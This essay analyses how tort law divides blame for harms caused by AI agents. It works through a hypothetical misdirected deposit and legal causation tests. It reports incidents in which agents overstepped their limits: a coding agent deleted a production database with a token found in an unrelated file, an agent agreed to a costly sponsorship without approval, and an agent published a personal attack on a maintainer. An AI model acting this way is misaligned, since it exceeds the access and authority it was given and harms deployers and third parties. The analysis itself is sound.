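# Apportioning blame for AI agent harms that have several causes

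## What does it mean for an agent's harm to have no single cause?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans steps, calls tools and acts, with little or no human approval of each step. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers, update records and make payments. Several companies usually contribute to one agent, and harm may result from how their contributions interact, even if each looked ordinary on its own. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such harms are difficult for liability law because they are hard to trace to specific design choices and because model developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility.

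Tort law, under which people claim compensation for wrongs done to them, has long had ways of spreading liability for a loss over the several parties that caused it. Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that the debate about AI has made little use of these methods because it tends to blame only one party, either the person who gave the instruction or the company that built the system.

### The agent loop

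Unlike a chatbot that answers a message and stops, an agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent's software puts the user's request into a prompt, the text that the model receives. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to call a tool, which is an outside program or data source such as a database or a payment service. If the model requests a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

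The model only produces text, and other software acts on it. A payment by an agent therefore requires a model to propose it and a program to execute it. The loop also carries errors forward, because a false tool output goes into the prompt and the model works from it at the next step. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of a made-up inventory figure that leads an agent to order far too much or too little. The framework also describes the usual controls around the loop: limits on what the agent can access, automatic filters, points where a human must approve an action, and logs.

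An agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of instructions, tool outputs and actions in one run. In Yao's account, the user gives an instruction at t0, the agent breaks it into subgoals at t1, and from t2 to tn it picks tools, evaluates their outputs and sometimes changes its plan. On this account, harm results from the whole trajectory, and it is a mistake to look for the one decision that produced it.

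### The parties behind the loop

Five kinds of party contribute to a trajectory. The user gives the instruction. The deployer is the person or firm that puts the agent to work and sets its permissions. The agent builder turns a model into an agent by adding instructions, tools and safeguards, and the model developer trains that model. A tool provider runs a tool that the agent calls, and one agent may depend on many providers.

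A single company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, controls both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent. Most agent builders do not control both. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that only the leading AI laboratories and Chinese developers ran their own models. Most of the others relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. HubSpot's Breeze agents run on OpenAI models, and HubSpot's business customers set up the finished agent by filling in templates. The index describes the result as a joint product of the platform and the business user, in which "neither fully controls or has visibility into the other's contribution".

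Outside tools also limit a company's control, even if it owns everything else. Codex restricts what its own command-line tool can do, but Bolin notes that tools from outside servers must enforce their own guardrails.

Deciding who held which role is harder than the list suggests, partly because sources define the roles differently. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a "deployer" is the organisation that adapts a model to a specific use, a role closer to the agent builder's. The EU's AI Act uses the terms "provider" and "deployer", and does not count a private user as a deployer. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues had two AI models apply the Act's definitions to a large collection of AI incidents. The models agreed closely on who the provider was, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 to 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give),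 but less closely on the deployer, at 0.66 to 0.84.

The list also assumes that a person chose the parts. Srinivasan, in a 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes systems in which one agent picks other companies' agents while it runs. A deployer may then not know which agents worked on its behalf.

### The misdirected deposit

In a hypothetical case with one party in each role, a client of a property firm asks the firm's agent to return her $90,000 deposit to her account on file. The firm is the deployer. A second company built the agent on a third company's model, and a fourth company provides the tool that holds client records.

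The agent's software sends the client's request to the model, which requests a call to the records tool. The tool returns an outdated account number that now belongs to someone else. With that number in the prompt, the model requests a payment, and the agent sends the money, which nobody can get back. A confirmation step would have caught the error, but the firm had switched it off.

| Condition | What would have happened otherwise | Who stands behind it |
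|---|---|---|
| The request | With no request, the agent would have had no deposit to return | The client |
| The wrong record | With the right number, the money would have reached the client | The records company |
| The payment | Had the agent stopped, the $90,000 would have stayed with the firm | The model developer, the agent builder, and the firm, which let the agent make payments |
| The disabled check | With the check on, the error would have come to light before the transfer | The firm |

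Without any one of the four conditions, the loss would not have happened. Lawyers call such a condition a but-for cause. The client's request is as much a but-for cause as the wrong record, yet she did nothing wrong. She asked for her own money and could not see the record or the switch. The table also shows that conditions and parties do not match one to one. Three companies were involved in the payment, and two of the conditions trace back to the firm.

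The disabled check is realistic. According to Staufer and colleagues, HubSpot's Breeze requires approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval.

### Cause, fault, liability and division

People who ask who was responsible for the lost deposit may want to know what caused the loss, who was at fault, who is liable, or how the parties should divide the cost. Ordinary language blurs these questions. "The firm caused this" can mean that the check would have prevented the loss, that the firm should have left it on, or that the firm should pay. Wright and Puppe (2016) argue that lawyers' causal language is also ambiguous, and that the factual question of cause needs separate treatment.

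*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability with that party's relevant decisions removed and the rest held fixed as far as possible. The same subtraction works for the four conditions of the deposit case. The loss was certain with all four in place and impossible if any one was missing, so each scores 1 − 0 = 1. The measure identifies all four as causes but cannot rank them, so the client's request gets the same score as the disabled check.

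Fault depends on how a party's behavior compares with what it should have done. Hu and colleagues assess it separately from causation, by considering what a reasonably informed actor in the same role should have foreseen. The client could not have foreseen a stale record, so in their scheme she bears no responsibility despite her full causal score. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) makes the same distinction for toolmakers. If a provider's model upgrade lets an existing tool do things its maker never planned, the toolmaker still contributes causally to what follows, but there is less basis for blame.

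How much each company in the deposit case is at fault depends on facts the story leaves out. The records company would be much more at fault if the client had reported her new account a year earlier than if the old number had lapsed the day before. IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as payments, which makes the firm look careless, but it also warns that people who approve a constant stream of requests stop reading them. Tencent lets users of its coding agent relax approvals on low-risk projects for that reason. A firm might be able to justify dropping the check on small refunds, but probably not on a $90,000 payment.

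Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, offers a simpler rule, the "downstream principle", under which whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it. If a tool returns a false result, the agent should reject it, and the agent's owner is responsible for the agent. This shifts responsibility from the records company to the property firm. But an old account number looks exactly like a current one, so an agent can reject it only if it has something to compare it with. The principle therefore gives firms a good reason to install checks, but it is a weak guide to who was careless. It even extends to the client, because Burgess gives the end user the final responsibility for using the chain of services at all. In most cases, Burgess thinks a compromise between several parties is more likely than a single culprit.

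Liability is a legal duty to pay the injured person, and not everyone who helps cause an injury has that duty. A law-and-economics reference text on FindLaw explains that an act causally linked to an injury leads to liability only if the law also judges it closely enough related to the harm. Liability doesn't always follow fault either. The firm's contract may require it to return the deposit even if nobody was careless. The records company may have been careless and still owe nothing, if the firm accepted terms of service that put the risk on the customer and a court upholds them.

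An AI agent can be a cause of harm without being liable for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* notes that the law already deals with damage done by animals, vehicles and fire. A court can likewise find that software did the damage, and then has to look for a person or company to pay. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists several parties that might be responsible when an agent misbehaves: the owner, the user who triggered the behaviour, the deploying organisation, the developers of the agent's framework and the model provider.

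Dividing the loss comes last, and only if more than one party is liable. Suppose the firm and the records company are both liable. Their final shares must add up to the client's $90,000 loss, however many parties contributed to it, and courts often set those shares by percentages of fault. Causal scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. The scores for the four conditions in the deposit case add up to 4, and more causal analysis of that kind can't convert them into dollars.

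### Four causal structures

Several causes can combine to produce a harm in at least four ways, and the deposit case illustrates one of them. Removing one contribution has a different effect in each.

In the deposit case, the harm required all of the conditions together. Hu and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which an agent's add-on skills each pass a safety review but break regulations when combined. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* takes up the philosopher Luciano Floridi's moral version of the idea, that many local interactions, none of them good or evil in itself, can add up to an outcome that matters morally. In cases like these, the removal test yields many causes because every party made a difference, and each party can blame the others.

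Sometimes either of two conditions is enough to cause the harm alone. Suppose a ticket website can handle 1,000 requests a second. Two agents from unrelated firms malfunction at the same moment, each sending 1,200 requests a second, and the site goes down. If only one agent had malfunctioned, the site would still have gone down. Each firm can therefore truthfully say that its own agent made no difference, and a court that looked only at but-for causes would have to conclude that neither agent caused the crash.

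The same website can also fail through small contributions that add up past a threshold. IMDA lists overwhelming an outside system with requests among the harms that agents can do, and this can happen without a malfunction. If fifty agents each send 30 requests a second, the total is 1,500. No agent could crash the site alone, and removing any one would still leave 1,470 requests, enough to crash it. With 34 agents, the total of 1,020 also crashes the site, but removing one brings it down to 990, which the site can handle. Each agent is therefore a but-for cause when there are 34 of them but not when there are 50, although every agent does the same thing in both cases. Hu and colleagues discuss slower build-ups, such as slight biases that compound over weeks or months. Inspecting a single step would not reveal these, and the record of one trajectory may be too short to show them.

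A harm may also continue because nobody performed a duty to step in. Suppose that an agent relies on an invented stock figure and orders too many goods for three days. Alerts go to the deployer's operations staff and the agent builder's support desk, but each team assumes that the other is dealing with them. This cause is a failure to act, unlike the firm's decision to switch off the confirmation step. Other people also failed to stop the orders, but their inaction doesn't count as a cause because they had no duty to intervene. An investigator therefore has to settle part of the question of fault, namely who had a duty to act, before finishing the list of causes. If either team could have stopped the agent alone, the inaction of each was a but-for cause. If stopping it required both teams, each can say that responding alone would have achieved nothing.

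## What happened in real incidents where the blame was shared?

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS in nine seconds. PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. It was the deployer, and Cursor was the agent builder. Anthropic was the model developer, as the agent ran on its Claude Opus 4.6 model. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, was the tool provider. PocketOS and Railway both published detailed accounts, which agree on most of the steps but not on whose failings mattered.

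### From a routine task to a deleted database

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the first account the next day in an X post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the software that customers don't use, when it ran into a credential mismatch, a kind of login problem. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database on Railway.

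To delete a volume, a program needs an access token, a string of characters that works like a key. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volume deletions. The agent used it in a request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands. The request identified the volume only by an ID code, which didn't show whether the volume belonged to staging or to production, the live version of the software.

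The deletion affected production. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote a "confession" saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. But as Live Science noted in *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a model generates such text from patterns and the current conversation.

The agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, which carried out the deletion at once. A person who deleted it through Railway's website would have had two days to restore it by clicking a button. Railway had introduced this grace period eight months earlier (*Changelog #0252*, 2025) but had not extended it to the API.

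This missing delay resembles the disabled confirmation step in the misdirected deposit case. Each safeguard would have caught an error that looked like a normal command. But the property firm had switched off its own check, whereas PocketOS could not switch on a delay that Railway had not built. Railway's role also differs from the records company's, because Railway's API correctly carried out a valid request, while the records company's tool returned false information.

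The backups disappeared along with the data. In the post, Crane quoted the warning "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" from the *Backups* page of Railway's documentation. The newest copy PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

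### The data came back two days later

When Crane wrote the post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered it on Sunday. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the team had restored PocketOS's backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

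The recovery greatly reduced the harm that needs explaining. On Saturday, three months of bookings seemed permanently lost. By Sunday evening, the harm to PocketOS and the rental firms was a weekend of disruption and emergency work, which was still a real loss.

After the agent had finished, a delay in restoring the database became another cause of much of the disruption. The agent deleted the database on Friday afternoon, and restoring it took half an hour once Cooper was involved. If Railway had restored it on Friday evening, the rental firms would have had their records back before Saturday's customers arrived.

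It is unclear why the delay lasted so long. Crane reported alerting Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes, and quoted a reply in which Cooper said the deletion should not have been possible. Yet in the same post Crane complained that Cooper had not personally responded in public. After the recovery, Crane said Cooper had stepped in "the moment he found out". These statements are hard to reconcile, and they leave open whether Railway was slow to investigate or the right person heard about the problem late.

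### Could PocketOS have used a safer token?

Railway gave its side on 28 April in a blog post by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both companies had reasons to present the facts favourably. Crane had contacted lawyers, and Railway had other customers to reassure. Their main factual disagreement is about the token.

According to Crane, Railway did not let users limit a token by type of action, environment or resource, so every token in effect gave full access. Crane also said that nothing on the token-creation screen warned PocketOS how much access the token gave. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered several levels of access. An account token reaches everything the user can reach, a workspace token reaches one team's projects, and a project token reaches one environment within a project. Outside apps can also use OAuth, which lets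 the user approve specific permissions. PocketOS's token was the broadest type. Abdelwahab conceded that the process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

Railway was right about environments. Around January 2026, one of its employees told a customer, thazhemadam, in the Railway forum thread *Generating tokens for PR deployments* that a project token works only in a single environment. The same reply supports Crane on types of action, because the employee added, "We do not offer more granular permissioning." About a year before the deletion, another customer, bfkazmierczak, had asked in *Feature Request* for tokens that could not perform destructive actions, and received no reply.

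The employee's reply to thazhemadam also shows how customers could follow Railway's advice and end up with a token far more powerful than their task needed. This customer wanted only to read the status of temporary test deployments and would have preferred a narrow token. But a project token could not cover environments that came and went, so the employee recommended a token created at the account level and limited to one workspace.

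A narrower token might have saved PocketOS's database, depending on where the company's domains were. A token for the staging environment could not have deleted the production volume. But PocketOS wanted the token to manage domains, and if those domains belonged to the live service, it would have needed a production token. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, pointed out that even Railway's narrowest production token would have allowed someone to delete production volumes. In that case, PocketOS could still have lost the database after choosing the narrowest token that met its needs.

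The two criticisms of PocketOS therefore need to be judged separately. Leaving a production key where the agent could find it was a but-for cause of the deletion, unless the agent would have found another key. Choosing an account token over a project token may have made no difference. A token that allowed only domain changes would have prevented the deletion, and it was up to Railway to offer one.

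Crane later accepted part of the first criticism. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes Crane as saying that PocketOS's mistake was "having a production key on our computer". But Crane also compared the services that PocketOS had paid for to a car sold with airbags that turn out not to exist, and asked whether that would be the driver's fault. The comparison fits Railway's missing undo period fairly well, because an airbag limits the injury from a crash without preventing the crash. A driver who caused the crash can still complain that the airbag was missing, though its absence does not remove the driver's part in the crash.

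### What happened to the backups?

The companies also described the backups differently. Crane argued that copies in the same volume as the original were not backups in any useful sense, because one deletion removed both. Abdelwahab said that the deletion only made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's interface, and that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" for every customer at another location in case of events such as a fire or a hardware failure.

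That explanation fits the recovery, but not everything Railway had told its customers. Ten days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had lost three months of data when something overwrote a volume. In mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026), *Volume accidentally overwritten*, the customer asked whether Railway had any copy of its own. Railway's automated support account replied that Railway had no "infrastructure-level snapshots" beyond the backups customers set up themselves. The support bot may have been wrong, or Railway may not normally offer its disaster backups to customers who make mistakes. In its public explanation, Railway did not say which kind of backup it used to restore PocketOS's data.

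Fault depends more on what customers could have known in April than on what Railway turned out to have. Railway warned in its documentation that deleting a volume would delete its backups, and that warning counts against both companies. PocketOS had a good reason to keep a recent copy elsewhere but had not kept one, and Railway knew how destructive the command was when it left the API without an undo period.

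### The missing side of the story

Neither Cursor nor Anthropic appears to have commented publicly on the deletion. ABC News asked both companies for comment, according to Leib, and Live Science asked Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) noted that neither had addressed its part in the incident. The public account of how the agent went wrong therefore comes almost entirely from the deployer, who had an interest in blaming the agent.

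Crane made a serious case against Cursor. The company advertised "destructive guardrails" that could stop commands from damaging production environments, and it recommended human approval for sensitive operations. In December 2025, a Cursor team member had acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which should restrict the agent to reading files until a person approves its plan. Crane also said that the agent's actions violated both PocketOS's project rules and Cursor's built-in instructions.

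The rule against destructive actions that Crane quoted from the agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than it looks. It refers to commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, and the agent did not use git to delete the volume. The rule's wording does not cover deleting a database, although its purpose plainly does. A rule against guessing fits the facts better, but a model can follow such a rule only if it detects that it is guessing.

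Crane also does not say in the post whether Plan Mode was on, or whether PocketOS had allowed the agent to run commands without approval. If the agent was supposed to ask first and did not, Cursor's safeguard failed. If PocketOS had turned approvals off, its position is closer to that of the property firm in the deposit case. Cursor's guardrails may also not have covered a web request to another company's API. The agent's session log could help settle this, and Crane later went through it on screen in a recorded interview, according to ServiceNow's *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?*.

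Separating Cursor's contribution from Anthropic's is even harder. Anthropic's model produced the command, but Cursor wrote the model's instructions and built the software that executed the command. A better model might have stopped to ask about the login problem, and a better safeguard in Cursor's software could have blocked the command even if the model still produced it. Crane concentrated on Cursor and Railway, and left the division between Cursor and Anthropic for a later post.

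The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* shows how a public record can simplify shared blame. It lists Cursor, its parent company Anysphere and Anthropic as the alleged developers, and PocketOS and Crane as the deployers. It includes Railway's API among the systems involved but doesn't list Railway as a developer or deployer. An automatic classification on the same page gives the main cause of the risk as "AI", which leaves out the token, the backups and the lack of an undo period.

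### What changed after the deletion

Railway made the clearest changes. By the time of Abdelwahab's post, it had extended the 48-hour undo period to deletions through the API and had also delayed the deletion of backups. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, said the incident had prompted the API change. A copy of Railway's database documentation from August 2026 is also more direct than the old warning. It says volume backups do not protect against deleting the volume, and it recommends exporting the data separately to guard against that.

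The changes to tokens were more limited. Railway now advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access. In November 2026, Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026) announced that a workspace's administrators could see and revoke all of its tokens. Previously, only the person who created a token could do so. This makes a forgotten workspace token easier to find, but in early December 2026 Railway's *Public API* still listed no ordinary token limited by type of action. An agent that finds a production token could still delete the database, though the database's owner would have two days to notice.

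Railway also promoted other protections that were less relevant to the accident. A feature called Guardrails let administrators block certain actions, but the two restrictions available in April concerned public network access and would not have stopped a deletion. Railway also encouraged customers to connect agents through its newer server for MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools), which offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. Crane criticized Railway for advertising this server the day before the deletion, saying it relied on the same unsafe permission system. But PocketOS's agent had not used the server, so Crane's objection concerns the risk of future accidents and does not help explain this one.

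Crane wanted vendors to go further, for example by requiring confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner, and by limiting tokens by type of action. Crane also argued that instructions to a model should never be the only safeguard, because nothing forces the model to follow them. Railway's undo period meets that last demand, since it works whether or not the agent follows its instructions. But it does not require a confirmation, and it does not help an owner who fails to notice a deletion within 48 hours.

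### A sponsorship agreed overnight

In the PocketOS deletion, the agent's command caused the damage directly, but an agent can also do harm through people who accept its promises. Yao recounts a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent approached people with links to the event, bargained with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000.

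Heyneman said he could not pay. The organizers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

The agent pursued the goal it was given by a means that Heyneman had not approved, and this gap is central to Yao's legal analysis. No tool had returned false information, and no access token had been misplaced. Requiring approval before any financial commitment would have prevented the agreement. The agent builder could have made this the default, or Heyneman could have limited the request to free meetings.

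The people on the other side also contributed to the dispute. If the businessman knew that software was writing the messages, he could easily have called Heyneman to check before treating the sponsorship as settled. After hearing that Heyneman could not pay, the organizers chose to threaten him with exclusion. The dispute would not have happened without the agent's promise, but the organizers could also have prevented it by not holding him to that promise.

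The size of the loss is also uncertain. Heyneman paid only part of the 24,000 francs, and that money got him into an event he wanted to attend. If he would have paid for entry anyway, the agent may have caused him little loss beyond the trouble of the dispute. If he wanted only free access, most or all of the payment could count as a loss. An analyst would need to know which is true before saying what the agent caused.

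### An attack on a software maintainer

Unlike PocketOS and Heyneman, the person harmed in a third case had not chosen to use the agent involved. Yao recounts that in February 2026 a software maintainer named Shambaugh reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack after its code contribution was rejected. A maintainer looks after a piece of software and decides which outside changes to accept.

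The agent ran in a setup similar to OpenClaw, software for personal agents that start work on a schedule, keep a memory between sessions and send messages for their owners. Its operator, the deployer, had reportedly allowed it to look for bugs, propose code changes, respond to activity on the code-sharing site GitHub and write a blog. The operator gave it few instructions and did not review the attack before publication.

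Each permission had an ordinary use, but together they let the agent respond to a rejected contribution by publishing an attack that no person had read. Without permission to blog, the agent would have had one less way to publish the attack, and requiring approval for each post would have given the operator a chance to stop it.

The maintainer's rejection was also a but-for cause, but an innocent one, like the client's request in the deposit case. Reviewing contributions was the maintainer's job, and a normal rejection doesn't invite a personal attack. The maintainer also had no control over the agent's settings, so couldn't take the precautions available to PocketOS and Heyneman.

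The operator's responsibility depends heavily on the instructions they gave. An operator who told the agent to hit back at critics would have contributed much more directly than one who asked it only to fix bugs and describe its work. The reported facts are closer to the second case, so the clearest human contribution is the operator's failure to review posts. The model and the agent builder's safeguards also matter more in that case, because nobody specifically requested the attack.

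An undo period like Railway's would have been less useful here, because deleting a post does not make people forget it or remove any copies. A check before publication would have been more useful, and the operator could have provided one.

The table separates the conditions in the three incidents. Where several parties appear in a row, each controlled a different part of the condition.

| Incident | Condition | Who controlled it |
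|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | A production key in a file that the agent could read | PocketOS |
| PocketOS deletion | A token for managing domains that also allowed deletions | PocketOS chose the token; Railway decided which types to offer |
| PocketOS deletion | A command to delete a volume, based on an apparent guess | Anthropic trained the model; Cursor supplied instructions and safeguards; PocketOS gave the agent its task and access |
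| PocketOS deletion | Immediate deletion through the API | Railway |
| PocketOS deletion | No recent backup that PocketOS could restore by itself | Railway linked backups to the volume; PocketOS had no recent separate copy |
| PocketOS deletion | Two days without the data | Railway, which held the recoverable copy |
| Davos sponsorship | An open-ended request | Heyneman |
| Davos sponsorship | A financial commitment without approval | The agent builder and Heyneman |
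| Davos sponsorship | Reliance on the promise and pressure to pay | The Swiss businessman and the organizers |
| Attack on the maintainer | A rejected code contribution | The maintainer, who had no control over the agent |
| Attack on the maintainer | Permission to publish without review | The operator |
| Attack on the maintainer | The text of the attack | The model developer, the agent builder and the operator, through training, safeguards and instructions |

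## How does the law find a cause when several things had to go wrong?

To win a negligence claim, an injured person must prove that the defendant's carelessness was a factual cause of the harm. This is separate from whether the harm was foreseeable and whether a later event ended the defendant's responsibility. Courts usually decide factual cause with the but-for test. That test gives absurd answers in some cases, so lawyers have developed several other tests for those cases.

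### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, careless conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that juries should use this test in most negligence cases, including those with several possible causes. Laura Doull had gone to a medical practice three times with shortness of breath, which the nurse practitioner, Anna Foster, attributed to asthma and allergies. Foster missed the blood clots in Doull's lungs, and Doull died four years later of a related disease. The jury found that Foster had been careless but had not caused the death, after hearing expert evidence that an earlier diagnosis would not have changed the outcome because the disease was already well established.

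Doull's family argued that the but-for test could not work with several possible causes, because none of them could be the only but-for cause. The court replied that a harm can have any number of but-for causes. The family's mistake is common. *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (Wright, 2001) describes a California case in which the defense lawyer argued that a claim over a child's drowning had to fail if the child's inability to swim was a but-for cause. By the same reasoning, the property firm in the deposit case could escape liability by pointing out that the client had asked for her money.

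Wright also explains that the real events should be compared with a version in which only the careless part of the conduct changes, and by no more than it takes to make the conduct careful. In this case, the records company's tool would return the client's current account number, or the firm would leave the confirmation step on. Either change would have saved the $90,000, so if both companies were careless, the carelessness of each was a but-for cause. The agent builder and the model developer are harder to assess. Their software made the payment, but the test applies only to careless conduct, so someone suing them must first identify what they should have done differently. If the builder should have made confirmation compulsory for large payments, its failure to do so was also a but-for cause.

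The answer depends on what would have happened otherwise, which can be hard to prove. The deposit case assumes that the confirmation step would have caught the error. In a real dispute, the firm could argue that its employee approved every request without reading it and would have approved this one too. If a court believed that, it would find that switching off the check made no difference to the loss, just as Foster's missed diagnosis made no difference to Doull's death. The employee's handling of earlier requests would be the best evidence either way.

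### Two causes that were each enough

The but-for test fails when two causes were each enough to produce the harm. The standard example, described in Kohn's *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*, is *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, a 1920 Minnesota case. Sparks from a railway engine started a fire, which merged with another fire of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. If the other fire would have burned the property anyway, the railway's fire was not a but-for cause. The court still treated the railway as a cause.

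A variant of the deposit case has the same structure. Suppose the agent checks the client's account with two records tools, Tool A and Tool B, which belong to different companies. Both return the old account number. The agent's instructions are to use the older account if the tools disagree, because fraudsters often pose as customers and supply new account details.

If Tool A alone had returned the right number, the tools would have disagreed and the agent would still have paid the old account. The same is true of Tool B. Under the but-for test, neither company's error caused the loss, although the money would have reached the client if both tools had been right. The firm's disabled check is still a but-for cause, so the client could still sue the firm, but the two records companies would escape liability only because both made errors.

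The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and academics, addresses this problem in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts may choose to follow. Section 26 makes the but-for test the general rule, and section 27 adds an exception. When there are several acts, each counts as a factual cause if it would have been a but-for cause of the same harm at the same time had the others not occurred. Either tool's error would have been a but-for cause without the other's, so both records companies are causes under section 27.

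The case is harder if only one company was careless. Suppose the client had told Tool A's company about her new account a year earlier, but Tool B's company had no way of knowing about it. Section 27, as Sebok (2024) reads it, follows *Anderson* whether the other cause was wrongful or innocent, so Tool A's company would still be a cause. Kohn reported during the COVID-19 pandemic that the Institute was debating whether to deny compensation when the other cause was innocent. Supporters thought it unfair to make a defendant pay for a harm that would have happened without any wrongdoing. Kohn objected that careless defendants could then escape liability by pointing to an innocent cause. For example, a nursing home that gave its staff no protective equipment could blame an infected resident who did not understand the risk.

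### The NESS test

The NESS test covers both ordinary cases and cases like *Anderson* with one definition. The name stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the idea in 1959, building on David Hume and John Stuart Mill, and Wright later named it and widened its scope. Under the test, a condition was a cause of a harm if and only if there was a set of conditions, including that one, for which three things are true:

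1. Every condition in the set actually existed.
2. Together, the conditions in the set were sufficient for the harm.
3. Without the condition in question, the rest of the set would not have been sufficient.

In the original deposit case, the four conditions form one set sufficient for the harm, and each is necessary to that set, so the NESS test gives the same result as the but-for test.

The results differ in the variant. One set of conditions consists of the request, Tool A's wrong answer, the agent's instructions, the payment they led to and the disabled check. This set is sufficient for the loss without Tool B's wrong answer, because the agent would have paid the old account whichever number Tool B returned. It is not sufficient without Tool A's wrong answer, so Tool A's error was a cause. The same reasoning, applied to a set with Tool B's wrong answer in place of Tool A's, shows that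 Tool B's error was also a cause.

The test also covers contributions that were neither necessary nor sufficient alone. Wright's example is *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a 1904 New York case in which 26 mills discharged waste into a creek. Each mill's share was trivial, but the combined waste made the stench on the plaintiff's land unbearable. The fifty agents that overload the ticket website raise the same problem. It takes at least 34 of them to crash the site, and each agent is a cause because it is a necessary member of some set of 34. Section 27 is harder to apply here because it refers to acts that would each have been a cause "alone", although the Restatement's commentary allows for competing sets of causes.

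A condition that would have caused the harm but did not contribute to it does not count as a cause. If one fire destroys a house before a second fire arrives, only the first is a cause. The same applies to agents. Suppose an agent calls Tool B only if Tool A reports a recent change of account. Tool A returns the old number and reports no change, so the agent pays the wrong account without calling Tool B. Tool B also holds the old number and would have led to the same mistake, but its record is not a cause because the agent never used it.

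The agent's instructions can therefore change which companies count as causes, even if both tools hold exactly the same wrong record.

| How the agent uses the tools | But-for causes | Causes under the NESS test |
|---|---|---|
| It calls both and stops if they disagree | Both wrong records | Both wrong records |
| It calls both and uses the older account if they disagree | Neither wrong record | Both wrong records |
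| It calls Tool B only if Tool A reports a recent change, and uses the older account if they disagree | Neither wrong record | Tool A's wrong record only |

Jane Stapleton, another tort scholar, proposed a method closer to the but-for test. An investigator removes other factors one at a time to see whether the factor under investigation ever makes a difference. In the variant, removing Tool B's error turns Tool A's into a but-for cause. Wright objects that this method does not reliably show which of several possible causal processes actually took place. In the last row of the table, correcting Tool A's record would make the agent call Tool B, whose error would then make a difference. An investigator who forgot that the agent never actually called Tool B could wrongly count it as a cause.

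Many scholars accept the NESS test. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, reported that most saw it as an improvement on Hart and Honoré's version and that no critic had undermined its central idea. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, claimed that courts that knew about the test increasingly accepted it, though Wright is not a neutral judge of this. Wright concedes that jurors, and even most lawyers, can't be expected to apply the test in full technical detail. Like the but-for test, it also does not determine who was at fault.

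The test is harder to apply to AI models because it relies on knowing what was sufficient for what, and a model can respond differently to the same prompt. If the model would have paid the old account in nine runs out of ten and asked a question in the tenth, the wrong record was not strictly sufficient to produce the payment. An investigator can avoid part of the problem by treating the model's actual output as one of the conditions in the set, as above, but still needs other evidence that the model relied on the wrong record to show that the record contributed to the loss. In the deposit case, this is easy to show because the account number in the payment matches the one in the record. It would be much harder if the agent had made a vague judgment based on dozens of documents.

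### Why the Restatement dropped "substantial factor"

The first two Restatements treated cases like *Anderson* differently, requiring that a defendant's conduct be a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm. Conduct could be a substantial factor only if it was also a but-for cause, except when two active forces were each sufficient to cause the harm.

The phrase caused trouble because many courts used it without that definition. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, largely following the third Restatement, gave several reasons for abandoning it in most negligence cases. The word "substantial" can make the test too strict, because a jury may excuse someone whose conduct was necessary for the harm but seems minor. It can also make the test too lenient, because a jury may blame someone for serious carelessness without deciding whether the carelessness made any difference. The word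 also mixes the question of what happened with a judgment about who deserves to pay.

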